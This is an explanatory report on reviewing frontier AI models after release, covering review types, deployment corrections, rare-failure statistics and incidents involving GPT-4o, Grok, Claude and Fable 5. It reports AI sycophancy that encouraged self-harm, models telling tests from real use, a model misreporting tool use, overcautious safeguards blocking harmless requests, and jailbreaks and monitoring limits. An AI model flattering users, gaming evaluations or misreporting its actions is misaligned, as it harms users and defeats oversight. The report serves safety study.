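# When to review a frontier AI model after its release

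## What is a review after release, and what can it still change?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. "General-purpose" means a single model can write software, interpret lab results, draft contracts and, with the right tools, work through long jobs on a computer with little supervision. What the model learned in training is stored in its weights (or parameters), a very large set of numbers that stays fixed until someone trains the model further. Release is the day the model becomes available outside the company that developed it.

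Before release, developers test a frontier model for dangerous abilities and for gaps in its safeguards, meaning the refusal training, filters, monitoring and access limits that should prevent misuse. These tests miss some problems. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis written with guidance from more than 100 experts, warns that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous abilities could escape notice before release. Models also get far more use after release than in any test. According to the report, at least 700 million people were using the leading AI systems every week by early 2026.

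A post-deployment review is a structured look back at a released model that can change a decision about it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the core of the work as comparing real outcomes with the developer's earlier risk analysis and watching for risks that the analysis left out. Monitoring supplies much of the data, but a review also requires someone to decide whether to keep the model as it is, tighten its limits, loosen them or withdraw it.

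### Three forms of release

In a limited preview, the developer gives access to selected partners. With public access, anyone who accepts the terms can use the model through an app or a programming interface (API), while the weights stay on servers that the developer or its cloud partners run. With an open-weight release, anyone can download the weights and run the model on their own machines.

One launch in June 2026 combined the first two forms. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Both run on the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards. Later that month, OpenAI temporarily limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers approved by the US government, according to AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude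 models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026).

Developers also move a model from one form of release to another. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese company Z.ai, which co-developed the framework, released GLM-5.3 first to vetted security partners, then more widely and through the API, and finally as open weights. "Time since release" is therefore a slightly ambiguous measure. It is counted from the first outside access, but two months of use by forty partners gives a model only a small fraction of the exposure (cumulative use) that two months of public access would.

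The movement goes one way only. A developer can open the weights of a closed model later, but nobody can close an open one.

### Four kinds of review

An **incident review** starts from a specific harm, failure or near miss. Investigators establish the sequence of events, look for the causes and decide what must change. The developer usually has to take part because it holds the model's logs, though a company that built its own product on the model may hold the rest of the records. Regulators and independent investigators can also conduct the review if they have access to both sets of records.

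A **capability reassessment** does not require an incident. Testers repeat the tests of what the model can do, using the best elicitation methods known by then, meaning the prompts, tools, computing budget or extra training that draw out a model's full ability. This is worthwhile because the first tests may have underestimated the model. Ziosi and colleagues point out that evaluators may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or weaker tools than later users will. Developers, government institutes and specialist testing organisations can all run these tests, and if the model's weights are open, any laboratory with enough computing power can too.

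A **safeguard reassessment** checks whether the protections against misuse still hold. It usually looks for jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model give help its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak works across many requests. The result can differ sharply from that of a capability reassessment of the same model. When Amazon researchers found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic tested several weaker models and concluded that they could do the same things the researchers had got Fable 5 to do. By Anthropic's account, a safeguard had failed without exposing any new dangerous ability, but outsiders have good reason to want to check such a conclusion for themselves.

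An **impact review** studies what the model does to users, third parties or society, such as whether students learn less or employers hire fewer people. University researchers and statistical agencies are often better placed than developers to do this, because the evidence is in schools, clinics and payrolls. But they need to know who used which model and for what. Ziosi and colleagues sort the relevant information into three groups: where companies have integrated a model, how people use the resulting applications, and which harms or wider effects follow. They find that much of the information in the first group comes from voluntary self-reports, surveys and public registries.

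Choosing a reviewer means trading access against independence. Developers have the most access but also the most to lose from a bad result. Outside reviewers often have only the model's outputs to work from, and reviews based on outputs alone tend to understate risk. Even in a nominally external audit, the developer may choose and pay the auditor, set the scope and have the power to veto publication.

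### What changes while the weights stay the same

It can make sense to test the same weights twice, because a test result also depends on things that can change: the system the model runs in, the people using it, and what they know about it.

The system around the model changes when someone adds tools, gives the model a memory of earlier sessions or lets it spend more computing power on each answer. Bengio and colleagues attribute large recent gains in mathematics, software engineering and science to that last change. Smaller adjustments can matter too. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) imagine a company whose only change is to raise the number of prompts a customer may send per hour. Software agents that used to stall after a few minutes then run without interruption, and some people use them for a political destabilisation campaign.

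The users change too. Preview partners are few, and the developer knows who they are. Public release brings in children, people in crisis, fraudsters and professionals who rely on the model for work its developer never considered. Other companies then build products on the model, and people who use those products may not know they are using it.

What people know about a model also changes after its release. Researchers publish better elicitation methods, users trade prompts, attackers learn which defences are weak, and defenders learn which attacks to expect. Fable 5 was the same model on 12 June 2026 as on 9 June, but by 12 June the US government knew of a method for bypassing its safeguards, and it acted on that knowledge.

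### What a developer can still do

The idea of preparing a set of corrections before anything goes wrong comes from the 2023 paper by O'Brien and colleagues, who borrowed from the way cybersecurity teams respond to incidents. They set out five groups of "deployment corrections":

- limits on users, such as blocking some accounts or admitting only approved ones;
- limits on frequency, such as a cap on prompts per hour;
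- limits on capabilities or features, such as filtering outputs or shortening the text a model can take in at once;
- limits on uses, such as barring high-stakes applications or cutting the model off from outside tools;
- shutdown, which ranges from removing the model from the market to destroying it.

A developer can combine these restrictions, and the proposal recommends doing so within a four-part routine of preparation, monitoring, execution and follow-up. It covers only models whose developer controls access. It treats most of the restrictions as unenforceable for a model with downloadable weights.

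In everyday terms a developer can patch, restrict, roll back or withdraw, and each option works differently once the weights are public.

| Correction | Model on the developer's servers | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | One change reaches every user | The change reaches only those who install the new version |
| Restrict | The developer blocks accounts, caps use, filters outputs or switches off tools | Anyone with a copy can remove the filters; a hosting service can restrict only what it hosts |
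| Roll back | The developer returns all users to an earlier version | Existing copies keep working |
| Withdraw | The developer ends the service | The developer can stop distribution, but the copies remain |

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast two OpenAI models. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, learned that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and went back to the previous version. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. Rollback can be quick for hosted models. Z.ai said in a company survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had tested a worldwide rollback within 12 hours.

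Fable 5 was corrected several times after its release, with drawbacks for users. On 12 June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everybody. It then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the reported technique, and service resumed on 1 July. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Blocked requests go to a weaker model.

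A review can also loosen a restriction. Fable 5 was released with almost all biology questions blocked, because Anthropic could not yet distinguish dangerous questions from harmless ones with enough confidence. Anthropic then worked on the filter for several weeks. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published on 7 August, reports about 85% fewer biology requests diverted to a weaker model in the company's tests. Overcautious safeguards also do harm every week that nobody files incident reports about, such as when a patient cannot get a lab result explained.

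A model becomes harder to correct as it ages. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days. O'Brien and colleagues observe that neither had been available long enough for many other products to depend on it. Withdrawing a model that hospitals and power companies have built into their operations could itself endanger people.

Once a developer releases a model's weights openly, most of the remaining measures depend on others. Tse and colleagues list hosting platforms, which can control access to the copies they serve, and techniques for tracing which base model a modified version came from. Reviewers can still warn defenders and influence the decision about the next model. They can do little about copies already in circulation, which is a strong argument for doing as much of the review as possible during a staged release,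 before the weights go out.

### From the event to the public

Several delays separate a harmful event from a public account of it. Someone has to detect the event and understand it, which means reproducing the failure, finding the cause and estimating how many people it affected. Someone with authority has to decide on a correction and carry it out. Someone also has to disclose the event to the authorities, the people affected or the public. The detection lag is the time from the event to its discovery by someone able to act on it. The disclosure lag is the time from discovery to disclosure, so it overlaps with the work of understanding and deciding. A company can disclose an event before it understands the cause, and the law sometimes requires it to.

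Good logs and open reporting channels speed up detection, and experienced investigators speed up understanding. The decision comes faster if the company has named a decision-maker and agreed on triggers, which are conditions set in advance that start a review regardless of the schedule. Detection was fast for Fable 5, with the government acting three days after release. Understanding the problem, building the new classifier and settling the matter with officials took until 30 June, and the detailed public account appeared that same day. Because the model was offline during those 18 days, users lost service but faced no further risk from the delay.

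A review schedule mainly affects how soon a company finds faults. If the company reviews the model every eight weeks, thoroughly enough to catch a given fault, that fault cannot stay hidden for much more than eight weeks, even if nobody complains.

### When a review is informative

A review is informative once its likely findings could change a decision. A review on the first afternoon usually can't do this because there is almost no evidence to examine. A review after two years may not either, if users have already moved to a newer model. Between those points, each week of waiting gives better evidence but allows more harm. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, in which acting early can entrench measures that do not work and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

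An invented example makes the trade concrete. A developer adds a feature that lets its model pay users' bills. The feature is worth $40,000 a week to users in total. The developer sees a 20% chance of a hidden fault that would cost them $100,000 a week in wrong payments. On those odds it makes sense to launch, since the expected loss is $20,000 a week. If the fault exists, though, switching the feature off saves a net $60,000 for every week that remains. Suppose the feature would otherwise run for a year, and reviews raise no false alarms. The value of a single review in week *t* is then

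V(t) = p × d(t) × (52 − t) × $60,000 − c

where *p* is the 20% chance that the fault exists, *d(t)* is the chance that a review in week *t* would find it, and *c* is the cost of the review, say $65,000.

Payment complaints take time to accumulate, so let *d* be 10% in week 1, 80% in week 4 and 95% in week 12. Before subtracting its cost, a review is worth about $61,000 in week 1, $461,000 in week 4 and $456,000 in week 12. The week 1 review is worth less than it costs. The week 12 review has better evidence than the week 4 review but is worth slightly less, because wrong payments have continued for eight more weeks. The developer can also review in both week 4 and week 12. The second review then catches a further 15% of faults and adds about $72,000, slightly more than it costs.

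If the developer would keep the feature running whatever the reviews found, both reviews would be useless, however good their data. Reviewing a fault in downloaded weights is also useless if no available correction can reach those weights, unless the finding changes what the developer releases next.

The numbers are made up. The hard part in practice is *d(t)*, which rises at very different speeds for different kinds of evidence and, for rare failures, depends more on how much the model is used than on the date. The formula also assumes that harm builds up steadily each week, but some of the harms that worry people most, such as an attack with a biological weapon, would happen all at once. Waiting for complaints is no use for those harms, so a review has to find the dangerous ability or the weak safeguard before anyone exploits it.

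## How fast does use expose rare failures?

A short formula links the amount of use to the chance that a rare failure has already occurred. Let *p* be the rate of one kind of failure per conversation, and let *E(t)* be the exposure by day *t*, counted in conversations. A single conversation avoids the failure with probability 1 − *p*. If conversations are independent of one another, all *E(t)* of them avoid it with probability (1 − *p*) to the power *E(t)*, which is almost exactly exp(−*pE(t)*) when *p* is small. The chance of at least one failure by day *t* is then

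1 − exp(−pE(t))

The product *pE(t)* is the expected number of failures. The chance that the failure has occurred at least once is 63% when this number reaches one and 95% when it reaches three.

A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has a 1% chance of appearing in a pre-release test of 100,000 conversations. After release, at 10 million conversations a day, the chance that it has appeared at least once is 63% by the end of the first day, 86% by the second and 95% by the third.

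### What a clean test rules out

If testers run *n* conversations and see no failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The bound is the failure rate *p* at which testers would have a 5% chance of seeing no failure in *n* conversations, so exp(−*pn*) = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

If testers see no failures in 100,000 conversations, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 33,000. At 10 million conversations a day, a failure at that rate would happen about 300 times a day. To lower the bound to 1 in 10 million, testers would need 30 million conversations without a failure, as many conversations as the model has in its first three days of use.

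The rule also holds only if testers recognise every failure they see. If they miss half, the bound doubles. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, were more cautious when they searched ChatGPT traffic for kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI was not yet tracking. They counted on their audit to catch a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times in the sample, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds at once. With about 700,000 sampled items, they could rule out only new kinds of misbehaviour more common than about 1 in 35,000. The rule of three would have given 1 in 233,000.

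### From the first failure to the first report

Most failures reach the developer only if somebody notices and reports them. A user who gets a plausible wrong answer may never notice the error, and a fraudster who gets help has no reason to report it. If a share *r* of failures leads to a report, the formula still works with *rp* in place of *p*.

If *r* is 1%, the failure that was 95% likely to occur within three days has a 95% chance of being reported within about 300 days, and a 50% chance within 69 days. On average, the failure will have happened 100 times by the time anyone reports it. A single report can look like a fluke or a user's mistake. If the developer acts only on the third report, it has a 95% chance of receiving that report within about 630 days.

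Raising *r* therefore greatly shortens the wait for the first alert. If automated monitoring caught half of all occurrences, the wait would fall from 300 days to six. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, the safety document that accompanied the model, reports that the company monitors all outside use of the model with tools for signs of misaligned behaviour, which takes significant computing power. It also reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so wider coverage does not guarantee that the monitor catches a larger share of occurrences.

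### Does use spike at launch?

So far the examples have assumed steady use. Launches attract publicity, though, and it is natural to expect a burst of curiosity that fades. Suppose the model gets its steady 10 million conversations a day plus an extra 30 million a day at launch, with the extra part decaying exponentially over a time constant of seven days. Exposure in millions of conversations is then

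E(t) = 10t + 210 × (1 − exp(−t/7))

This comes to 322 million conversations by day 14 and 1,110 million by day 90. The first 14 days account for about 29% of the 90-day total, compared with 16% under steady use. With the spike, the failure has a 95% chance of occurring at least once within about 19 hours, instead of three days. The spike speeds up the first report much less, because it adds only as many conversations as 21 ordinary days.

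The best public data show a different pattern. They come from OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers and apps send requests to hundreds of models. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, collected daily figures from January to April 2025, which covered the launches of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In all three cases, use jumped and then levelled off within a few weeks, although use of Gemini 2.5 Pro kept growing slowly. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, studied more than 100 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) on the same platform. They found that the surges in use after major open-weight releases lasted beyond the release weeks, which they interpreted as a sign of real production use.

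Use of an expensive model can grow slowly at first, even with a lot of publicity. Fable 5 cost about $10 per million tokens, and a month after launch it made up only 6% of Anthropic tokens in data the investor Tunguz cites from Ramp, a business spending company. But the model had been offline for 18 days of that month, so the figure is weak evidence of how fast a model at that price would normally spread.

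Growth in use can push exposure even later. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), weekly use of OpenRouter rose roughly 109-fold, from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. A single model rarely keeps pace with the whole platform for long because its successor takes over. Fradkin saw use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fall as soon as version 3.7 arrived. Token counts also overstate the growth in conversations because requests have become longer.

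The table compares four patterns of use for the same failure, which occurs at a rate of 1 in 10 million and is reported 1% of the time. The last row applies OpenRouter's overall growth rate to a single model, so it is an extreme case.

| Pattern of use | Share of the first 90 days' exposure in the first 14 days | Days until a first report is 95% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Steady 10 million conversations a day | 16% | 300 |
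| The same, plus the launch spike | 29% | 280 |
| Two-week climb to 10 million a day, then steady | 8% | 310 |
| 10 million a day at first, then growth at OpenRouter's pace | 11% | 150 |

For use through an API, a climb followed by a plateau is a better default assumption than a spike. Consumer apps may behave differently. OpenRouter has no data on ChatGPT's own app, and Fradkin warns that OpenRouter's traffic leans heavily towards programming and role-play characters. A company with a popular app can also make a new model the default for everyone, so use does not climb gradually. ChatGPT users were sending 2.6 billion messages a day in July 2025 (Harvard Gazette, 2025). If one model answered all of them and failed once in 10 million messages, it would fail 260 times a day from the start.

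### Early users are a poor sample

The formula uses a single failure rate, but *p* is an average over different people and tasks, and the mix changes. In early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's launch, about 80% of its weekly users had typically male names, according to the Harvard Gazette. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues) reports that the gender gap had narrowed greatly by mid-2025 and that use was growing faster in lower-income countries. A review based on the first few months would have covered relatively little of the later user base.

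The mix of uses can also change abruptly. Aubakirova and colleagues report that programming often made up more than 80% of the use of xAI's models on OpenRouter until late November 2025. Then some consumer apps began offering an xAI model for free, and the share of role-play, academic and other general use rose. Total use can also hide turnover among users. In the study's best-retained groups of new users, about 40% were still active in the fifth month, and most groups kept far fewer, so even flat total use may include a steady flow of newcomers.

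Suppose a model released in July has a failure that occurs only when it helps young children with homework, once in a million such conversations. In July, these make up 0.1% of the model's 10 million conversations a day. After 30 days there have been 300,000 of them, and there is a 26% chance that the failure has occurred at least once. In September their share rises to 10%, and there is then a 95% chance that the failure occurs within three days.

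Seeing no failures in July would also have made reviewers too confident. By the rule of three, 300 million conversations without a failure give an upper bound of 1 in 100 million on the failure rate, but the true rate in September is ten times that. July's homework conversations alone support a bound of only 1 in 100,000. Reviewers should therefore count exposure separately for each important group and kind of use, as far as privacy and the available data allow.

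The probability of a failure also depends on how a request is worded. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had another model paraphrase 309 harmful questions 25 times each, without trying to trick the model being tested. Some paraphrases changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. If a few phrasings carry most of the risk, the first failure may not occur until someone uses one of them, and many people may then hit it together if they share the prompt. Conversations would no longer be independent, so the formula's dates would be less reliable and could be too early or too late.

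### Failures that need long conversations or long tasks

Counting conversations gives a one-line question the same weight as a three-day coding job, but in a long conversation small errors or concessions can build on each other, because the model's earlier replies become part of what it reads next. Suppose a failure can occur only after 100 exchanges, one conversation in 10,000 gets that far, and one in 10,000 of those fails. At 10 million conversations a day, only 1,000 a day are long enough for the failure to occur, and the chance of seeing it at least once takes 30 days to reach 95%. A representative test of 100,000 conversations would include only about ten of that length.

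An agent is a model that works through a task by using software tools, and each tool call is another chance to fail. Williams and colleagues note that a typical agent task can involve hundreds of tool calls. If something goes wrong once in a million calls, a task with 300 calls fails about once in 3,300 attempts. Some failures also depend on what happened earlier in the task. Williams and colleagues observe that an unexpected tool failure often causes misaligned behaviour, so a test in which every tool works can miss it.

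Users have been moving towards longer tasks. Aubakirova and colleagues report that the average prompt on OpenRouter grew from about 1,500 tokens to more than 6,000 in under two years, and that programming requests often exceed 20,000. A new model may get short trial questions in its first days and long tasks only after companies have connected it to their code and data. The number of completed long tasks is therefore a better measure than the number of conversations of whether use has had time to expose failures in such tasks.

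### Forecasting rare failures before release

Waiting for a failure to happen is an inefficient way to measure its rate, so researchers have tried two main alternatives. They extrapolate from small tests to large deployments, or they replay real traffic on an unreleased model.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) took the first route. The same prompt can produce a safe answer on one attempt and a harmful one on the next. The researchers call the probability of the unwanted behaviour the prompt's "elicitation probability", and they measure it even when it is tiny. At large scale, much of the risk comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities. They convert each probability *q* into a score, −log(−log *q*), and take the ten highest scores in the test set. Extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, suggests the top scores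 should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. To make the forecast, they extend that line from the number of prompts in the test to the number in deployment.

The team, mostly at Anthropic, tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated prompts for each. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes and models they tried, 72% were that close. An underestimate may lead a developer to release an unsafe model. Their method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores.

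These results cover at most a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts. Starting from 1,000 test prompts, that reaches a million, or less than two and a half hours of use at 10 million conversations a day. The experiments also drew the test and "deployment" prompts from the same source, whereas in real use attackers adapt to the model and users find new things to do with it.

Measuring the tiny probabilities is expensive in itself. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful questions to five small open-weight models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions when it answered each once, but 74% drew at least one harmful answer in 10,000 attempts. To avoid so many attempts, the researchers use importance sampling. They build an unsafe version of the model, in which harmful answers are common, and weight each answer *x* by how much less likely the real model is to give it:

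estimated rate = average of harmful(x) × P_real(x) / P_unsafe(x)

Here harmful(x) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. A harmful answer that is 1,000 times more likely to come from the unsafe version counts as a thousandth of a failure. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match brute-force estimates. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, report a 30-fold reduction on another small model, also using a less safe variant. Angell and colleagues tested only single questions on models that do not reason at length before answering. Their method needs access to the weights, so it suits developers and reviewers of open-weight models. Nobody has yet shown how well it works for long agent tasks.

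Williams and colleagues took the second route at OpenAI. They took real ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after one of the user's messages, and had the unreleased model write the next reply. Automated graders checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about using a tool. After release, they ran the same graders on real traffic and compared the results. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series between August 2025 and March 2026.

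For kinds of forbidden content whose rate changed by at least half from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had caused trouble before, was right in 7. Predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in how often it used the browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. It did this 35.2 times per 100,000 replies, 21 times the predicted rate of 1.7. The researchers attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments.

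Two details weaken the result somewhat. The team improved its method and revised the forecasts after GPT-5.4's release, although nobody on the team had yet looked at the outcomes. Also, for GPT-5.4 the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, though it came closer than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where rates had really changed.

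Williams and colleagues compared their GPT-5.4 forecasts with traffic from days 7 to 21 after release. A service with 10 million conversations a day would produce their sample of 700,000 in under two hours, so a reviewer would not need to wait weeks for enough data to measure failures that occur several times per 100,000 replies. But failure rates change over time, so even a large sample from one afternoon could mislead. For the median category, the rate varied more during a single model's deployment than between one model and the next, though OpenAI was also changing the models' instructions in that period.

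Replaying agent tasks is harder, because the new model may call tools that the old one never used, and letting it act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses. On a sample of internal coding tasks, they gave this simulator the original records, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A model asked to tell real runs from simulated ones picked the simulated run as real 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* describes a later use of the method on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra set off about half as many high-severity alerts as GPT-5.6 Sol.

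Outsiders can make rougher estimates from public chat data. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) argue in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that governments and independent researchers also need to test models under realistic conditions. When the OpenAI team replaced its private traffic with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The estimates were still accurate enough to tell common failures from uncommon ones.

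Replaying a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of producing a failure that occurs once in 10 million, and old conversations cannot show how people will use an ability that no earlier model had. Extrapolation can estimate the rates of rarer failures, but only for behaviours that somebody has thought to measure. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing the forecast after release, using the highest elicitation probabilities found in real traffic. A developer could then estimate how much more use would make a serious failure likely, and look for a remedy before that point.

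## Which faults have shown within days or weeks of release?

A fault that affects one conversation in a hundred should occur within moments of a large release, because users start so many conversations. Yet developers have taken from 16 hours to more than a month to correct faults that ordinary users could see. It took them time to notice the faults, find the causes, and decide whether the behavior was a fault at all.

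Bing Chat is the best-known early case. Microsoft opened the chatbot to a limited group of users on 7 February 2023, and in its first ten days people published conversations in which it insulted them, threatened them or declared its love. On 15 February Microsoft acknowledged that the model could go wrong in sessions of 15 or more questions, and two days later it capped sessions at five questions.

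### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Bing Chat was a new product, but many of the visible faults since then have come from changes to products people were already using. GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT for almost a year when OpenAI began rolling out a new version on 24 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout finished on Friday, and staff watching feedback and early use could see by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new problems.

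The update had passed several checks before release. It did well in OpenAI's automated tests of behaviour and in an A/B test, in which a small share of users received the new version. OpenAI had researchers working on problems related to sycophancy, but none of the automated tests it used to approve launches measured it. Some of the expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the positive test results and launched the update.

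The A/B test results were weaker evidence than they looked, because OpenAI's A/B tests count users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had added a reward signal (a score used in training) based on the same ratings. A model that had learned to earn approval through flattery would therefore do well in the test because of that fault. OpenAI concluded more mildly that its A/B tests lacked the right signals to show the problem in enough detail.

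OpenAI reviewed the incident twice. It published the first review, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, late on 29 April, according to VentureBeat (2025). In that review, OpenAI blamed the problem on giving too much weight to short-term feedback and promised better training and more testing, but did not explain how the update had got through the existing tests. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison called the first review "relatively thin". In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison (2025) welcomed the second, published on 2 May, as much more thorough.

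The second review added a likely cause. Several changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together they may have weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The review also disclosed the testers' doubts and OpenAI's decision to launch anyway. OpenAI said it would now let behavioural problems block a launch, even on qualitative evidence alone. It also promised to announce small updates. It had not announced this one because it expected the change to be subtle. Users who don't know about an update are less likely to attribute a strange answer to it.

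Three days of evidence were enough to justify the rollback, and OpenAI needed another five days to publish a useful explanation. It was right not to wait for the explanation, because it could return to a previous version and had little to lose by doing so.

### Grok's posts and images

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answers people publicly on X, the social network Musk also owns. In July 2025 it posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July accidentally brought back a set of old instructions, which changed how Grok interpreted users' posts. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. By the evening of 8 July, xAI had acknowledged the posts and said it was removing them, according to Bloomberg Government's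 *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025). xAI gave the fuller explanation on 12 July. It also removed the old code and published Grok's new system prompt.

The 16-hour figure depends on when the fault is taken to have begun. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI had already changed Grok's instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. If that change contributed, the fault began a few days earlier than xAI's account implies. An outside reviewer would want the full list of recent changes, not only the one the developer blames.

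People noticed the mistakes quickly in both cases because Grok posted its replies publicly on X, where anyone could see them, copy them and try to provoke more. xAI credited X's millions of users with helping it find the problem quickly.

In the second Grok case, the signal was just as public but the response was much slower. On 29 December 2025, X offered users a feature for altering real photos, as The Independent reports, and people used it to digitally undress women and children. Indicator reports that two days later the detection company Copyleaks was seeing roughly one nonconsensual sexualised image a minute in the stream it watched. Computer Weekly (2026) reports that the research group AI Forensics looked at 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from 25 December to 1 January and found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of the images. Part of that sample predates the feature, so the practice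 may have started earlier.

The UK's online safety regulator, Ofcom (2026), contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain how it was protecting users. On 9 January X limited the feature to paying customers. On 14 January it announced measures to stop Grok editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) cites reports that people in the UK, France and Belgium could still make such images the next morning, and that the changes did not cover the Grok assistant built into X.

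The early counts gave little idea of the scale. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, later estimated that Grok had produced just over three million sexualised images in 11 days, or about 190 a minute. The New York Times (2026) counted only images of women and put the figure at 1.8 million or more. Copyleaks monitored only part of the stream and counted only nonconsensual images, so its figure is not directly comparable. Most of the harm was done before a reliable total was available, but one image a minute was already enough to justify switching the feature off.

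X had less reason than OpenAI to think its model was malfunctioning, since Grok was altering photos as users asked. People were making most of these images with ordinary requests, although Musk suggested that "adversarial hacking" of prompts might sometimes produce unexpected results, which the company would fix immediately. The delay came in deciding what to do, and an earlier review would have shortened it only if the reviewer had the authority to suspend the feature.

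Outside review has been even slower. Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January. In a 3 February update, Ofcom (2026) said that such investigations typically take months, and that UK law did not let it investigate whether the standalone Grok service had created illegal images. In October, it narrowed the X investigation to illegal content and to complaints and reporting, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) still listed the case as open on 14 October, more than nine months after the feature appeared.

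### Claude's intermittent faults

Three bugs in the systems that run Anthropic's Claude models made the models worse in August and September 2025, according to the company's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025). The first, on 5 August, began sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer texts. Two more appeared on 25 and 26 August, one of which occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, while the other sometimes removed the most likely next word from the model's options.

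On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers made the first bug much more common. Complaints jumped that day, but nobody immediately connected them with the change. At the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic opened an incident in the first week of September, according to its status log, *Model output quality* (2025). It fixed the routing on 4 September and published the postmortem on 17 September.

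Users had very different experiences. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Once a user's request went to the wrong server, their next few were likely to go there too. Among customers who reached Claude through Google's cloud service, fewer than 0.0004% of requests were misrouted. With the third bug, the same prompt could fail once and work the next time.

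Anthropic gives several reasons for the delay. Its evaluations did not pick up the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. The bugs also produced different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints did not point to one cause. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) says the problem looked at first like normal variation. It also quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who thought Anthropic was relying on more evaluations when it apparently lacked basic automated tests of the faulty code.

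A rough calculation suggests how ordinary complaints can hide a fault like the first one. Suppose users normally mark 5% of rated answers as bad, and mark 50% as bad when a request goes to the wrong server. If 0.8% of requests go wrong, the overall share of bad ratings rises from 5% to 5.36%. The number of ratings *n* needed for that rise to stand three standard errors above the usual rate is

n = 9 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.0036² ≈ 33,000

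If 16% of requests go wrong, the share rises to 12.2%, and about 80 ratings are enough.

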